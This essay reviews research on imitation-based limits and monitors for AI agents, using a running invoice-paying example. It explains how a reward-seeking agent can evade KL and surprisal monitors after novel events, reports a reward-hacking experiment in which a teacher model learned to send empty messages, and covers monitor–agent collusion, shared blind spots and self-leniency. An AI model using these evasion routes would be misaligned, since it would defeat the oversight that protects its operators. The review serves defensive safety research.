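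It relies on a notion of simplicity. The description length K(x) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a short description, while the results of a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits. For an event, the description length is that of the shortest program that recognizes whether the event has happened. Recognizing that an invoice has arrived in a new currency takes little code, but matching one particular list of 500 invoice numbers takes a lot.

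The argument assumes that it is dangerous for an agent to earn nearly maximal reward. An invoice agent that earns reward for every settled invoice would earn the most by paying all of them at once, without making phone calls. Cohen and colleagues have more extreme cases in mind, in which a very capable agent takes control of the process that produces its reward. The assumption is not part of the theorem, but the theorem matters for safety only to the extent that the assumption is true. If an agent could earn the most reward by doing good work, a loose limit would do no harm.

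The imitator also has to allow for a range of behavior in situations it hasn't seen. When the first invoice in a new currency arrives, the records don't show how the clerk handles such invoices. The clerk would most likely phone the supplier as usual. But the predictor must also assign some probability to other behavior, and under Solomonoff induction it assigns more to behavior with a shorter description.

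Reward-seeking behavior has a short description, even when the actions are complicated. A program can specify it with only a definition of the reward and code to search for the actions that earn the most.

Now let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, h the history so far, U the reward function, and v any target below the highest expected reward the agent could achieve. Theorem 1 states that there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies, in bits,

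KL(π‖β) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·β(h))

The constant d is the length of the fixed code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The last term comes from the search's stopping point, which is the target v times the probability that the imitator assigned to the history. The imitator here also predicts the agent's surroundings. The bound contains no term for how safely the clerk behaves.

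### How the proof works

For any program in the imitator's collection, one can write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts the reward-seeking policy π from then on. The extra code makes the twin longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.

Until E happens, a program and its twin give the same probability to everything the clerk does. No amount of data from that period can change the ratio of their weights. Since every program has a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight at the moment E happens, and all of them predict π. So for every later course of action *a*,

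β(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a)

and the logarithm of π(a)/β(a) is at most Δ.

If Δ were 20 bits, the twins would hold about one millionth of the weight. An agent with a limit of 20 bits could imitate the clerk until E, using none of those bits, and then seek reward for as long as it runs. The number of bits it uses doesn't keep growing, because the first few actions after E already greatly increase the twins' weight. Even if the clerk had handled ten million invoices without fraud, that record wouldn't prevent this, because all of it came before E.

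The value of 20 bits is only illustrative. Cohen and colleagues call d small without giving a number, and in an ordinary programming language even a basic search takes hundreds of bits. The theorem does not cover a total limit below Δ, but such a limit has a drawback, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. Unless the reference policy is already good, a tight penalty limits performance, and a loose one lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. Developers who set a limit per token may also allow a far larger total than they realize. At 0.1 bits per token, the total limit for an agent that writes 10,000 tokens is 1,000 bits.

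### Why more data helps so slowly

More training data improves the imitation in familiar situations and gradually leaves fewer simple, unprecedented events that could serve as E. For example, once an invoice in euros has appeared, the next one is no longer unprecedented. The remaining new events are more complicated, so K(E) rises and the agent needs a larger divergence to exploit them.

However, Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that "it is now step T" is always a new event, and some very large values of T have very short descriptions.

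The event in that result could lie in the distant future, when it may not matter to a company that will replace its agent in two years. A similar estimate works over shorter periods. A company that has processed t payments will reach another power of two by the time it has processed 2t. After a million payments, the next power is 2²⁰, and specifying the exponent 20 takes a little over 4 bits. After a trillion payments, the next power is 2⁴⁰, and specifying the exponent takes about 5 bits. A million times more data therefore adds roughly one bit.

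Cohen and colleagues describe the last term of the bound as harder to interpret, and point out that one can choose v to make the number simple. A rough calculation suggests that getting within 1% of the highest achievable reward this way takes about 7 bits for precision, plus about log₂ n bits for the number's size, where n is the total surprisal of the history. For a history of a billion bits, that's about 37 bits. The bound therefore depends on the amount of data, but only logarithmically, so collecting more data remains a poor defense.

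Ordinary events can also cause this problem. Cohen and colleagues compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An accounts department also regularly has to deal with new currencies, tax rules and software.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The plain model, which only predicts text, played a student in a conversation. A second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. After each student reply, another model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

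The plain Mixtral model was also the teacher's base policy. The teacher's total divergence from that policy was capped at either 10 or 20 nats (about 14.4 or 28.9 bits) per conversation. The researchers built this cap into the teacher's network after finding that a constant penalty per token either stopped having an effect once the teacher had found a rewarding strategy or prevented it from learning at all.

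With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each, and the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget at the start, to get the empty exchanges going. After a few empty turns, the plain model also gave further empty messages a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget in the same way but only partly succeeded.

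GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The first percentage in each cell is for the first teacher named:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

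When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total divergence budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same at a budget of 10 nats and rose at 20. The behavior was no closer to normal even though the divergence per token had fallen. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The researchers conclude that the agent acting as the teacher was within 10 nats of the imitation but probably further than that from the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. If a behavior has probability p in the data, an agent that always shows it diverges from the data's source by at least ln(1/p) nats. For the divergence to be 10 nats or less, a teacher would have to keep answering a student with silence in at least one in 22,000 comparable human conversations (e¹⁰ is about 22,026), which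 the researchers find implausible.

This is a guess about data that nobody counted. It also assumes that the teacher always goes silent, but the 10-nat teacher did so only some of the time. If it went silent in half of its conversations, silence would have to be rarer than about one in two billion in the data for the same conclusion to follow. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the exact calculation is much less so.

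The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitation into simple behavior that people rarely show, with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking behavior is simple because it seeks reward, since silence would be simple under any reward. The agent taught badly but did nothing catastrophic. The sample was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

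### From a training limit to a surprisal threshold

The theorem is about a limit on the agent's average divergence over its whole future. But a monitor with a threshold scores single actions or adds up their surprisal over a run, so each step of the argument needs to be checked separately for such a monitor.

A monitor that uses the imitator's predictions as its reference also inherits the probability the imitator gives to actions the human would never take. If the reference gives a probability of 0.1% to a payment the clerk would never make, the payment's surprisal is about 10 bits. A threshold of 8 bits would flag it, but a threshold of 12 bits would let it through. With the clerk's true probabilities, the 12-bit threshold would flag the payment too, because an event with zero probability has infinite surprisal.

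The inequality from the proof carries over in a stronger form, because it holds for every course of action and not only on average. In terms of surprisal,

s_β(a) ≤ s_π(a) + Δ

If the agent always acts the same way in the same situation, s_π(a) is zero, and the total surprisal of everything it does after E is at most Δ. A monitor that adds up surprisal over long runs must have a high limit, because ordinary work also accumulates surprisal. If Δ is below that limit, the monitor never raises an alarm, however long the agent keeps acting.

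A monitor that scores single actions has a better chance. If all 20 bits fall on one payment, a threshold of 8 bits catches it. But the theorem doesn't determine how the bits are divided, and if they were spread evenly over three actions, each would stay below 7 bits. Lowering the threshold to catch those actions would also flag all of the odd jobs that the clerk really does, because surprisal, unlike KL divergence, doesn't allow for the clerk's own variety.

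Reinforcement learning under a KL limit searches for behavior with high reward and low divergence, but monitoring alone does not. The theorem shows that a harmful course of action with low surprisal exists, but not that the agent will find it. The search would have to come from another source, such as an agent that plans with the monitor in mind or a company that keeps whichever version of its agent causes the fewest alarms.

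If the new situation E comes from outside, the result is evasion rather than capture, because nobody has changed the reference and the monitor would pass the same action under the comparison history h₀. It is capture if the agent's own unapproved behavior brought about E and the monitor would otherwise have flagged the action. In both cases, the monitor is weakest just after something new has happened, when staff also have the least experience to draw on.

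### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator rather than the measure of distance. They use a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which replaces the average over hypotheses with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives.

The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the clerk from highest current weight to lowest. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the clerk to choose.

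Suppose three hypotheses remain after the first invoice in a new currency:

| | Weight | Phone, then pay | Hold the invoice | Pay unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.099 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8695 | 0.1296 | 0.0009 |
| Minimum, α = 0.01 | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Minimum, α = 0.0005 | | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

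The average leaves the harmful payment at about 10 bits, so an agent that seeks it out can still make it. With α = 0.01, the imitator drops hypothesis C, gives the harmful payment zero probability and asks for help 30% of the time. With α = 0.0005, it also keeps C and asks for help 90% of the time. Keeping a reckless hypothesis leads to more requests for help but never makes the payment more likely, because one cautious hypothesis is enough to rule it out.

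The guarantee has two steps. If the true description of the clerk had starting weight w, and α is smaller than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops that description. For w = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. And as long as the true description remains in the set, the minimum can't exceed the clerk's real probability for any action. It follows that

KL(π‖β_α) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

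where β_α is the pessimistic imitator. Any agent within b bits of β_α is also within b bits of the clerk. This is exactly what an ordinary imitation couldn't provide, and it holds in new situations too.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true description of the clerk must be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model matches a person exactly. They also have no general advice on how to estimate w, which the designer must do to choose α. The clerk must never do the harmful thing and must be available to answer. The optimized agent must also be allowed not to act, because there may be no policy close enough to β_α.

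How often would it ask? Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer over time. If θₜ is the probability of a request at step t and |A| the number of possible actions, then the expected sum of the cubes satisfies

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

For realistic values of α, this bound is far too large to be useful. In a toy example, the imitator asked for help far less often than the bound allows. It learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. The bound for this case is above 10⁴², but over 20 runs the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked in roughly 4% of those.

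A monitor could use the same rule by scoring each action with its highest surprisal under any plausible hypothesis. In the example, the harmful payment's score would rise from 10 bits to infinity. The drawback would be false alarms instead of requests, and these alarms would be most frequent just after something new had happened.

The pessimistic imitator updates its hypotheses only on actions that the clerk chose, so the agent's own behavior never counts as evidence of what is normal. This prevents gradual drift in the hypotheses' weights, but the agent's actions can still affect the imitator's predictions because each hypothesis predicts the next action from the whole history, including what the agent did.

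### Versions that could run on real systems

Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no tractable approximation to test. A natural step would be to replace the set of plausible hypotheses with a few separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

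Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use Bayesian hypotheses. Their learner assumes that an action that was right in one situation is probably nearly right in similar ones, and it can ask a mentor when in doubt. They prove that, in general, any such learner either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding comes from a class that a standard online learner could learn, both the learner's shortfall in safety and its rate of requests for help can approach zero.

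For payments, the guarantee depends on what counts as similar. A transfer to a stranger and a transfer to the supplier may differ only in the account number. The guarantee requires that some way of describing payments put these two far apart, for example by including whether anyone has verified the account. The learner doesn't need to know which description does this.

The closest tractable relative of the lowest-probability rule is consensus sampling, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. One model, picked at random, produces a candidate answer. The method then computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer and accepts it with probability

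(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

It gives no answer after rejecting R candidates. With s = 1, it favors answers in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives them, as the pessimistic imitator does.

Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.0001 and 0.0001 to a harmful payment. Picking a model at random would produce the payment 30% of the time, while consensus sampling with s = 2 would produce it with probability 0.0001 per round. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of harm, the risk over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, so nobody has to write the definition down.

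The method sometimes gives no answer, and how often depends on how much the safe models overlap. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, on a scale where identical models score 1, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Bringing that below 1% takes 44 rounds, which allows up to 44 times the safe models' average risk. For long texts, the overlap can be close to zero even between harmless models, because they phrase things differently. The method works much better for short verdicts, and a monitor's verdict is just pass or flag.

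The evidence so far is limited. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures, and with four rounds it always gave an answer. But with only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, and Kalai and colleagues describe the source that hid the number as deliberately simple. They also warn that risk can build up over repeated calls, and an agent that pays invoices all day makes many calls.

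Agreement between models can be a useful signal for when to ask for help, even without a formal guarantee. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests this with four models from different families. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the models were unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those, compared with 95.6% when the panel had to answer every problem. On two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time, because all four models often made the same mistake. A monitor that asked for help only when its models disagreed would not have asked about any of those errors.

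## Collusion and shared bias between monitor and monitored system

A monitor that shares much of its training with the monitored system may classify a harmful action as normal from the start, even without drift or misleading context. Suppose a second copy of the invoice agent's model reviews every payment. The agent pays a changed, unverified account, and the copy approves it. This missed alarm could have at least five causes, which need different remedies but look the same in the log.

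| Case | Intent needed? | Communication needed? | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed coordination** | Yes | Yes | The monitor starts flagging such payments once the operator cuts the channel between the two. |
| **Tacit coordination between copies** | Yes | No | Without any channel, the monitor still passes payments that serve a shared goal and flags equally bad ones that don't. |
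| **Shared blind spot** | No | No | The monitor also passes the payment when a clerk or an unrelated model made it. |
| **Preference for familiar text** | No | No | The verdict changes when someone rewords the explanation and leaves the facts alone. |
| **Leniency toward one's own actions** | No | No | The same words get a milder verdict when they appear as the monitor's own earlier turn. |

Collusion means that a monitor recognizes misbehavior and passes it as acceptable, so only agreed and tacit coordination qualify. In the other three cases, the monitor's judgment is wrong. Agreed coordination may also be capture, if the agent's messages changed the verdict. Otherwise, the monitor would usually have passed the payment under the comparison history h₀ too, so returning to an older reference wouldn't help.

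People often coordinate tacitly, without communicating. Two friends who lose each other at a fair, for example, may both head for the entrance. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether language models can converge on such a focal point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to pick it without discussion. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, found that copies of one model often converge without communicating, more so in larger groups and less so when a group mixes two models. Tacit coordination between an agent and its monitor is therefore possible, but these results give little indication of how often it would happen.

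### Shared blind spots

Two models that learned from similar text can have the same gaps in their knowledge, and adding more such models as monitors helps less than one would expect. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

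All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. All nine were right on 290, so they were wrong on 15% of the items where they were all right or all wrong. About half of the shared errors came from reporting a contradiction where there wasn't one, which suggests a shared bias rather than chance.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that asking a monitor the same question in several ways and looking for contradictory answers does not expose a shared error that is internally consistent. If both the agent and the monitor treat an email from the supplier as proper verification, the monitor will give that answer however the question is phrased.

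The source of shared errors is harder to identify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the grading instructions or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers. The data can't separate these explanations. Some apparent blind spots may therefore come from unclear rules, which the finance department could fix by writing down what counts as verification.

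### Whether judges favor text they find familiar

Models tend to predict their own writing easily. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this is why some of them overrate it. They took pairs of answers from different models that people had already compared, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. That gap was the largest of the eight, and three of the models underrated their own answers.

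Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how predictable each answer was to the judge. Of the six judges they could test, five tended to prefer the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. When answers were equally predictable, most of the judges treated their own much like others. This suggests that the bias comes from familiarity rather than authorship. However, they couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities. They found the same preference for predictable text in some newer Llama models, but had no human ratings of those models' own answers.

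Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from all four families. They presented the pairs in both orders and collected 9,312 verdicts, and no model judged its own text. Because a judge might favor its own family simply for writing better answers, they held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others.

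Same-family answers were also more predictable, with a mean log-probability per token of −0.69 (natural log), compared with −1.38 for other answers. That is an average surprisal of about 1 bit per token, compared with 2. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, a same-family judge was about 35% more favorable before the adjustment and about 12% more favorable after it.

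Awuni and colleagues call this reduction descriptive rather than causal. Something else, such as a quality that the judge rightly values, might make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. Adding a variable to this type of model can also change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. The judges were also unstable, with the winner changing in 55.4% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped. The researchers counted those cases as ties, so their analysis may understate the family effect.

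Whatever its cause, the gap matters for a monitor that scores surprisal directly. If the same gap held for payment instructions, a 30-token instruction from the agent would have a surprisal of about 30 bits under a reference model from its own family, while one of the same length from an unrelated model would have about 60 bits. A threshold set on other agents' payments would be much too high for this agent.

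### Self-preference that familiarity doesn't explain

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism. GPT-5's ratio on the code tests was about 20, partly because 97% of all its verdicts were correct and it therefore very rarely passed other models' failures.

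To test familiarity, Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each of nine open models. The ratio on the code tests was still 1.48. Recognition mattered more, with a ratio of 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own outputs that it failed to recognize. But a quarter of all outputs can vary widely in predictability, and a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable among them. On a medical benchmark, the ratio in the same quarter was only 1.03.

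Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate the choices. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so each model had recognizable tastes. Yet self-preference disappeared in blind judging once the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges. Those two had used just two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

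Labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of its actual source. Familiarity can't explain this, because the selection was identical in both cases. In a second test with research proposals, the label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so it doesn't always raise scores.

These studies rule out familiarity as the only cause of self-preference, but they don't establish that it's a cause at all. None of the studies that measured predictability varied it experimentally. Awuni and colleagues identify the missing experiment, which is to make text more or less predictable to a judge while keeping its quality the same. Until someone runs it, a large gap in predictability is a reason to check a monitor for favoritism, but removing the gap might not remove the favoritism.

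### Leniency toward one's own actions

Many agents review their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently when the conversation makes the action look like its own. They had models rate the same action in two main formats. In one, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. They also had models act and rate themselves in a single reply.

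The four main datasets covered the correctness of code patches, the security risk of patches written after a planted comment had misled the model, 200 computer-use situations such as phishing emails, and an email simulation in which an agent could leak confidential documents. All ten models tested showed the bias in at least some settings.

In the test of code correctness, the model's ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a fresh conversation. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. This means that the share of pairs of one working and one broken patch that the model ranked wrongly rose from 1% to 8% and 11%, mostly because it rated broken patches higher.

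The effect could be much larger in individual cases. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after taking the action itself. Reversals in the other direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

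Simply telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect. Ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. This seems to conflict with the effect of labels that Chae and colleagues found, but their shift of 0.43 points out of seven is also small, and a story's merits are more a matter of opinion than a patch's security.

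Tests on fixed examples can miss the problem because developers usually test a monitor on recorded actions, most of which came from other models or from people. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even when the patch was placed in Claude's own turn, but the bias appeared when GPT-5 rated its own patches. This comparison changes the monitor as well as the author, but ratings across many pairs of models show the same pattern, with the largest shifts when a model judged its own work.

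A company that tests its self-reviewing invoice agent on last year's payments by clerks could therefore find excellent accuracy and set its alarm threshold accordingly. In use, the agent would rate its own bad payments more mildly than it rated the clerks', and some would fall below the threshold. The test has to use the agent's own actions. Even then, the tests by Khullar and colleagues were short, and nobody knows how strong the bias is after hundreds of steps of real work.

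### Coordination or correlation

Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias has much the same consequences as collusion, although the models involved are very unlikely to be scheming. A missed alarm that looks like collusion is therefore only weak evidence of scheming, and such misses can still happen when neither model is scheming.

Statistics on joint failures have the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 invoices are confusing. The agent pays 100 of the confusing invoices wrongly and makes no other mistakes. The monitor misses half of the wrong payments on confusing invoices and none on clear ones. If the company tests the monitor with errors planted evenly across all invoices, it will measure a miss rate of 5% and expect the monitor to miss five of the agent's 100 errors. The monitor will miss 50. This tenfold difference makes the monitor seem lenient toward the agent,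 but it arises only because both systems are less accurate on the same invoices.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the fundamental difficulty in monitoring for collusion as telling it apart from similar behavior that arises independently. Shared training data, similar designs and a common environment can all produce signals that look like coordination. Investigators of a human cartel may find the minutes of a meeting, but AI systems may leave no such evidence. In a new field of use, nobody may know what independent behavior would look like.

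Experiments distinguish collusion from shared bias better than logs do. An operator can show the monitor the same wrong payment attributed to different authors, with and without a communication channel between the monitor and the agent. If the monitor approves the payment every time, the likely reason is a blind spot. If it is more lenient only when the payment is attributed to the agent, the operator can test errors that benefit nobody, such as paying the right supplier twice. Leniency toward these errors would suggest self-attribution bias, which extends to ordinary coding mistakes that serve no goal. A colluding monitor would have no reason to overlook them. This comparison assumes the monitor behaves the same in tests as in real use.

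### How tests for collusion can measure something else

Some researchers look for collusion inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Published probes separated colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that most of this success came from the design of the tests.

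In one study, simulated committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. Some agents had a private instruction to steer the group toward the target unnoticed. Earlier tests had scored each discussion after the vote. Every successful collusion contains votes for the target by definition, so a rule that only checked for such votes reached an AUROC of 0.990. When discussions were scored before the vote, the same rule detected nothing, and the AUROC of language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

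In the earlier tests, a probe could also succeed by detecting the instruction to collude, since every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained in the published way could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A second published design, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

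They then trained a better probe with refusers among its negative examples. They also trained a "decision probe" on agents that had all received the same text and were free to join or refuse. To see what the probes relied on, they removed the instruction and the private messages and scored the same public messages again:

| AUROC, colluders against refusers | Instruction in context | Instruction removed |
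|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed colluders, refusers and honest agents | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Decision probe | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The better probe had mostly learned to detect the instruction and a note telling the refusers that they had declined. Removing text also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but the decision probe faced the same change and kept more of its accuracy. The decision probe still isn't a usable monitor. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of attempts, and more training examples didn't improve it.

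Comparing the probes with monitors that only read the discussion can also mislead. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best monitor of public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, while the better probe caught 86%. Much of that gap arises because the probe could detect the private instruction in the activations, not because it was better at analyzing the discussion.

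Probes may still be useful where a monitor can't see an agent's instructions. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The better probe separated those agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The probe did no better than chance on recorded cases of open collusion that nobody had instructed, while a simple word counter did well.

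If researchers order an agent and its monitor to collude, the test may measure only how well a detector finds such orders. Shared blind spots, familiarity and leniency toward one's own actions involve no order. A fair test must include pairs that receive the order and refuse it, and the verdict must come before anyone knows whether the harmful payment went through.

### Monitors from other model families

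The most common advice is to use a different company's model as the monitor, which does reduce favoritism. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on its own code with a majority vote of five models from different families, including GPT-5, GPT-5's ratio fell from about 20 to 4.2. Three of the other four models also improved. On a benchmark of simple writing instructions, no single reduction was large enough to rule out chance.

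It's less clear that diversity was the reason. Pombal and colleagues credit mainly the quality of the judges, and diversity to a lesser extent. But their regression predicts the average bias of a committee's members, not the bias of its vote, so it doesn't test either explanation well. Quality does matter for a monitor. On the code tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 95% of verdicts and Qwen3-235B on 65%, so replacing GPT-5 with Qwen3-235B would reduce favoritism but lead to many more ordinary mistakes.

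Diversity seems to help least against shared blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, all five judges assessed code tests that every model had failed, and they agreed more than chance about which failures to mark as passes. The correct verdict was always "fail", so this agreement consisted of shared mistakes.

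A company should therefore measure the overlap between its monitor and its agent instead of inferring it from their brand names. It can give both the same set of payments with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, and Wataoka and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of a model's judgments about text that is very predictable to it. Neither adjustment can correct an error that every judge makes.

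### Hiding the author and separating contexts

If judges favor text they recognize as their own, disguising that text might reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long texts and then compare their own answers with another model's. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge recognize it less often and choose the correct answer more often.

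In a further test, the judge paraphrased the competing answer so that both answers were in its own style, and self-preference rose again. With no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own incorrect one. This is also evidence that familiar wording is not the whole explanation, because making both answers familiar should have weakened the preference.

Disguise can therefore remove a monitor's favoritism toward a style, but not a belief it shares with the monitored system. It is also limited in practice because some details, such as account numbers, have no synonyms. For the invoice agent, it would be simpler to remove the agent's explanation and labels such as "your own payment".

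Starting a separate conversation for each review, as in fresh-context scoring, removes the cue that caused most of the self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues consider the bias relatively easy to avoid this way. Developers may be tempted to ask the agent a follow-up question instead, because that reuses computation and costs less. Separate conversations don't fix blind spots, however, or prevent two copies of a model from coordinating tacitly.

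### Measures against human cartels

Competition authorities have long dealt with collusion. Idowu and colleagues sort the authorities' methods into sanctions, leniency programs, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance, and propose an AI counterpart for each. The proposals mostly concern groups of agents that trade or negotiate, so they need some adapting to apply to a monitor and the agent it monitors.

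Leniency programs offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Each member has to worry that another will confess first, which makes the agreement unstable. An AI version would reward whichever system first reports the other.

Rewarding a system for reporting its own collusion works only if the system knows it is colluding and cares about later penalties. Idowu and colleagues concede that agents may collude without anything like awareness of it, and a monitor with a blind spot would not know there was anything to report. Rewards for reports also encourage false ones, and the threat of punishment loses force when a developer can easily reset or copy a system. Sanctions have the same problem, although in one simulation of pricing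 programs that Idowu and colleagues describe, a large enough penalty for prices above the market average brought collusion close to zero. Those programs learned directly from the penalty, which a monitor with fixed weights would not do.

Audits look much more promising because they don't depend on a confession. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying randomly chosen cases under changed conditions and checking whether the coordination persists when communication is disturbed or removed. For the invoice agent, staff could pick 50 approved payments a week and phone the suppliers. If a payment turned out to be wrong, they could rerun the monitor on it without the agent's messages. The calls would find the missed fraud regardless of why the monitor missed it, and the reruns would help identify the cause.

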